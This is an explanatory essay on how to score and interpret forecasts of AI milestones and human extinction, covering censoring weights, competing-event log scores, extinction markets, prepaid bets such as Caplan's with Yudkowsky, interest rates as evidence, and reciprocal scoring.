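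The weighted score works only if the censoring is uninformative, meaning that among tests with the same recorded characteristics, whether a test closes is unrelated to when a system would have passed it. Closures for lack of money might meet this condition. But if the organisers closed the four tests because AI was about to pass them, the true pass rate could be as high as 70%, and a forecast of 40% would still get the best weighted score.

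A pause in AI development usually violates the condition because pauses are more likely when AI is advancing quickly, as in the earlier example with a fast world and a slow world. If pauses count as censoring in that example, a forecast of 48% gets a better weighted score than the correct no-intervention probability of 54%. Calculating separate weights for the two worlds would fix this only if the record showed which world each case belonged to. Even then, only 37% of the fast cases would get through five years without a pause, so each one that did would have to count as up to 2.7 cases.

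### Scoring several possible outcomes

A forecast about the actual world should treat an event that rules out the milestone as a separate outcome. In *Survival Models*, Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024) combine this approach with the same weights and the logarithmic score. The forecaster gives a probability F_k(τ) that each event k comes first by time τ, and a probability S(τ) that nothing has happened by then. A case contributes ln F_k(τ) / G(t) if event k comes first, at time t ≤ τ. It contributes ln S(τ) / G(τ) if observation continues until τ and nothing has happened by then, and 0 if observation ends before τ with no event.

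Suppose a forecaster assigns a 52% chance to the milestone occurring within five years, 26% to a competing event and 22% to neither. The chance that observation is still under way is 80% after two years and 50% after five.

| What happens | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The milestone comes first, after two years | ln 0.52 / 0.8 | −0.82 |
| A competing event comes first, after two years | ln 0.26 / 0.8 | −1.68 |
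| Neither happens within five years | ln 0.22 / 0.5 | −3.03 |
| Observation ends before anything happens | | 0 |

Observers see only a share G(t) of the events that happen at time t, and dividing each observed event's score by G(t) corrects for this exactly, on average. If the forecasts are F₁, F₂ and S and the true probabilities are F₁*, F₂* and S*, the expected score is F₁* ln F₁ + F₂* ln F₂ + S* ln S. This is the same expected logarithmic score as with no missing answers. It is highest only when the forecasts match the true probabilities, so the rule is strictly proper as long as the weights are right.

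Researchers train a machine-learning model by adjusting it to improve a score called the loss. In *The Loss or the Architecture?*, Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (October 2026) tested whether the choice of loss matters more than the architecture, the model's internal design. They trained four architectures with each of three losses on 20 datasets, including hospital records and loan defaults. On the ten datasets with competing events, changing the loss affected the Brier score about twice as much as changing the architecture (0.053 versus 0.027, on a scale relative to a simple baseline). On the ten with only one type of event, the architecture mattered slightly more (0.086 versus 0.072).

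The weighted loss beat both others on all 20 datasets. With its original loss, DeepHit, a well-known model, improved by a median of 12% on a baseline that gives every case the same forecast. With the weighted loss, it improved by 26%. The weighted loss also came first on three sets of images from cancer patients, although the choice of architecture mattered more there than on the tabular datasets. One of the two losses it beat is also strictly proper, so a proper score does not guarantee a good model. All three researchers had helped develop the weighted loss, so a replication by another group would be useful, but the result held across an unusually large number of datasets.

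Each of those tables has more than 1,000 cases, and the largest has about 1.65 million. Researchers need that many to estimate the weights and to average out luck in individual outcomes. With a single question about human-level AI, they can do neither, and the weighted score is either zero or one number inflated by its weight.

The weights can still improve the incentives on a single question. Suppose the hazard of a capability is 0.20 a year, the hazard of losing its only test is 0.10 a year, and the two are independent. The capability then has a 63% chance of arriving within five years. If staff annul a five-year question when the test is lost, a forecaster's best report is 70%. If they also divide the score by e^(−0.10t), where t is the time in years at which the question settles, the best report is 63%. However, someone has to choose the 0.10 before the question opens, and if the hazard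 of losing the test is really 0.20, the best report is 70% again.

### Learning from a question that is still open

A question that is still open provides some information, because the milestone has not happened yet. *Split the Labor* (Wu, August 2026) describes a system that uses this information to forecast how cases in a company's records will end. The system divides the coming year into seven periods, which end after 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 and 365 days. For each period, it gives the probabilities that a case still open at its start will succeed, fail or stay open. The chance of success within 90 days comes from the first five periods, by the same method as in the earlier spreadsheet.

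In Wu's system, an open case contributes to the logarithmic score only through the probabilities of its having stayed open so far, with no assumption that it will eventually fail. A simpler system that predicted only "success" or "no success" would have to count open cases as failures or discard them. Suppose a case is still open after 60 days, and Wu's system had given it chances of 95%, 95%, 90% and 85% of staying open through the first four periods. The case adds ln(0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85), or −0.37, to the score.

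The system scored 0.921 on a measure of how well it ranked cases, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.805 for a simpler version and 0.185 for a random ranking. The test was easier than real use would be because it covered mostly cases that had already ended. About 18.5% of the test cases succeeded, compared with 4.2% of all cases within 90 days. Some inputs, such as a field that staff update as a case approaches its end, may also have revealed the outcome. The probabilities were poor. In one group of cases with a forecast of 2%, the true figure was 9%. Wu therefore uses the forecasts only to rank cases. The system's treatment of open cases in training is sound, but the results are weak evidence that its probabilities are reliable.

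The same method can compare forecasters of a single AI milestone before its deadline. A forecaster who assumes annual hazards of 0.20 for the milestone and 0.10 for a competing event gives each year a 17.3% chance of the milestone, 8.6% of a competing event and 74.1% of neither. If nothing has happened after two years, the forecaster's score is 2 × ln 0.741, or −0.60. A rival who gave each year 50%, 10% and 40% scores −1.83. The rival is already penalized for a shorter timeline, but the scores can't show who was right about the balance between the milestone and the competing event, because they depend only on the chance of neither.

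### Markets on extinction

After human extinction, nobody is left to score a forecast or spend a payment. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by a certain date, and its price is 20 cents. These are the results of trading 100 contracts:

| Trade | If humanity survives | If humanity goes extinct |
|---|---|---|
| Buy Yes for $20 | Lose $20 | Win $80, with nobody to spend it |
| Buy No for $80 | Gain $20 | Lose $80, with nobody to miss it |

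Traders who care only about money they can use do better by buying No, even if they think extinction is 90% likely, so their trades should push the price of Yes towards zero. Forecasters who want a good score also have an incentive to report 0%, because the answer is No in every future in which they receive a score.

The price may still stay above zero, because buying No ties up money. If the market lasts five years and savings accounts pay 4% a year, buying No is worthwhile only when Yes costs more than about 18 cents. Below that price, nobody who plans to hold a contract to the end has a reason to buy Yes or No, so a price of 5 or 15 cents is almost no evidence about the risk.

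Traders can also sell before a market resolves. *Mantic Monday* points out that in a market that runs for a century, someone who buys early can profit within a few years if later news changes other people's minds. A trader could likewise buy Yes on extinction at 7 cents and sell at 20 after an alarming accident. But selling early rewards traders for predicting how worried other traders will become, which may have little to do with the chance of extinction.

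Prices on Manifold show how hard such markets are to interpret. In September 2024, a page for the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed two related markets. The first, on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, stood at 7%. The second was on nearly the same question but was to be annulled in 2027, and it stood at 12%. Planned annulment protects people who buy Yes from losing money if humanity survives, but it also removes the penalty for a careless guess, so the higher price isn't necessarily the better estimate.

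### Bets paid in advance

A bet can avoid the problem if the person who expects to survive pays first. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if non-aligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). The world doesn't count as ended if biological humans are still living on its surface. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan explains that the pessimist gets money to spend while there is still time, and the optimist gets it back with a profit if the world survives. Caplan later bet Greg Colbourn on the same terms, paying $250 in return for $500.

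The bet is also a loan, although its odds look like 50%. Doubling $100 in 13 years is about 5.5% annual interest above inflation. Someone who could borrow at a lower rate after inflation would do better with an ordinary loan, however likely they think extinction is, because extinction would cancel either debt.

Suppose that cheaper loans are unavailable, and that the pessimist discounts future money at 2% a year even when survival is certain. The $200 is then worth $155 today, and the bet makes sense if the chance of survival is below 100/155, or 65%. Accepting would therefore show that the pessimist believes the risk is at least 35%. With a discount rate of 4%, that minimum falls to 17%. An outsider who doesn't know the pessimist's finances can't tell which figure applies.

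*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet with a nearer deadline. The optimist, who puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation since April 2024, which is equivalent to about 20% annual interest above inflation. Colbourn might accept these terms even if he thinks the risk is moderate, provided he believes that funding campaigns now could help prevent extinction.

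A commenter on that post objected that Colbourn would do better to donate his own money than to lock up twice as much to guarantee repayment. A pessimist who has to set aside the repayment has no extra money to spend, so the bet works only if the optimist will lend without full security. An optimist who sees a 20% chance that the pessimist won't pay should expect only €16,000 of the €20,000. The risk of nonpayment limits such bets mostly to small sums between people who care about their reputations.

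A bet doesn't need payment in advance when both outcomes leave people alive to pay, but the value of the money can still differ between them. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). If a dollar is worth the same to them in either outcome, they break even at a probability of 20%. If it is worth only half as much to them in the richer world where they win, they break even at 33%. Moll's side wins in every other case, including when a pause or a catastrophe prevents the growth.

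### Interest rates as evidence

Interest rates combine the beliefs of far more people than any bet does. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer soon. Both groups will lend only at a higher rate. In the standard economic model of saving:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption + hazard of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer. With impatience of 1% a year, a γ of 1 and growth of 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years corresponds to a hazard of 2.2% a year, which would raise the rate to 5.2%. If AI instead raised growth to 10% a year, the rate would be 11%.

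Low long-term rates are therefore some evidence that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction soon. An investor who disagrees can borrow at a low fixed rate and profit as soon as other investors become worried and rates rise, which can happen well before any extinction. This again depends on other people changing their minds.

Interest rates are too imprecise to measure smaller or more distant risks. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. Spread evenly over the period, even the 6% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to interest rates. Government borrowing, inflation and ageing populations can easily move rates by more.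 A high rate also couldn't show whether investors feared extinction or expected to become rich, and a low rate could mean they expected governments to pause AI development.

### Predicting what other forecasters will predict

Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts without a known outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide accurate forecasters into two groups that can't communicate with each other. The forecasters in each group predict the other group's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the most. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and forecast accurately, each forecaster's best strategy is to look for the true answer too.

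The method can reward forecasts that no outcome could settle, including the no-intervention probability. Karger and colleagues use it to ask what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This avoids the problem that a policy's adoption may be a sign of other things. For AI, a platform could ask how likely the milestone is within five years if a binding decision today ruled out any pause.

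In June 2021 they tested the method on ten questions that would be settled by the end of the month, such as the number of COVID-19 cases and the price of oil. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win a prize for accuracy, the second could win one for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win one by lottery. The median errors, on a standardized scale where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The first two did not differ significantly. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 compared with −0.61, p = 0.03).

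These results show that people work about as hard to match a good panel's forecasts as to predict real outcomes. But the test favoured the method, because the participants knew that the panel consisted of proven forecasters and the questions were about the next few weeks. Such forecasters have a long record of success over that period, while nobody has a comparable record on extinction or on worlds without a pause.

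In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many US deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to their highest-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

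The forecasters agreed, but they underestimated the death toll. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and there were nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

The main objection is that the method rewards agreement rather than truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Nobody gains by giving a different answer if everyone says zero, if everyone copies 100 million from a quick search, or if everyone reaches 500 million after careful work. They show that only the careful answer is stable if at least one forecaster is known to work hard and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. *Mantic Monday 11/15* likewise describes accuracy as the natural point of agreement if forecasters expect one another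 to aim for it.

Forecasters with unusual evidence or opinions have a reason to hide them. Suppose someone believes that the risk of extinction is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If payment falls with the squared distance from that median, they expect no penalty for reporting 1% and a penalty of 0.036 for reporting 20%. Large teams reduce the problem when the difference comes from evidence that others could find. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Large teams don't help when most forecasters have seen the same evidence and misjudged it. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though on average the difference was only 15%.

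*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends reciprocal scoring for existential risks. The method assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, which looks doubtful for AI. Rodriguez and Harris describe a later project in which 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the risk from AI by 2100. The concerned group started at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%, and they moved very little towards each other. Even the most useful question due to settle by 2030 was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who had to match the concerned group would do best to report about 25%, and one who had to match the sceptics about 0.1%. If an organiser mixed the two groups, the median would depend mainly on how many of each had joined. On a question this divisive, publishing the two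 groups' forecasts separately would be more informative.
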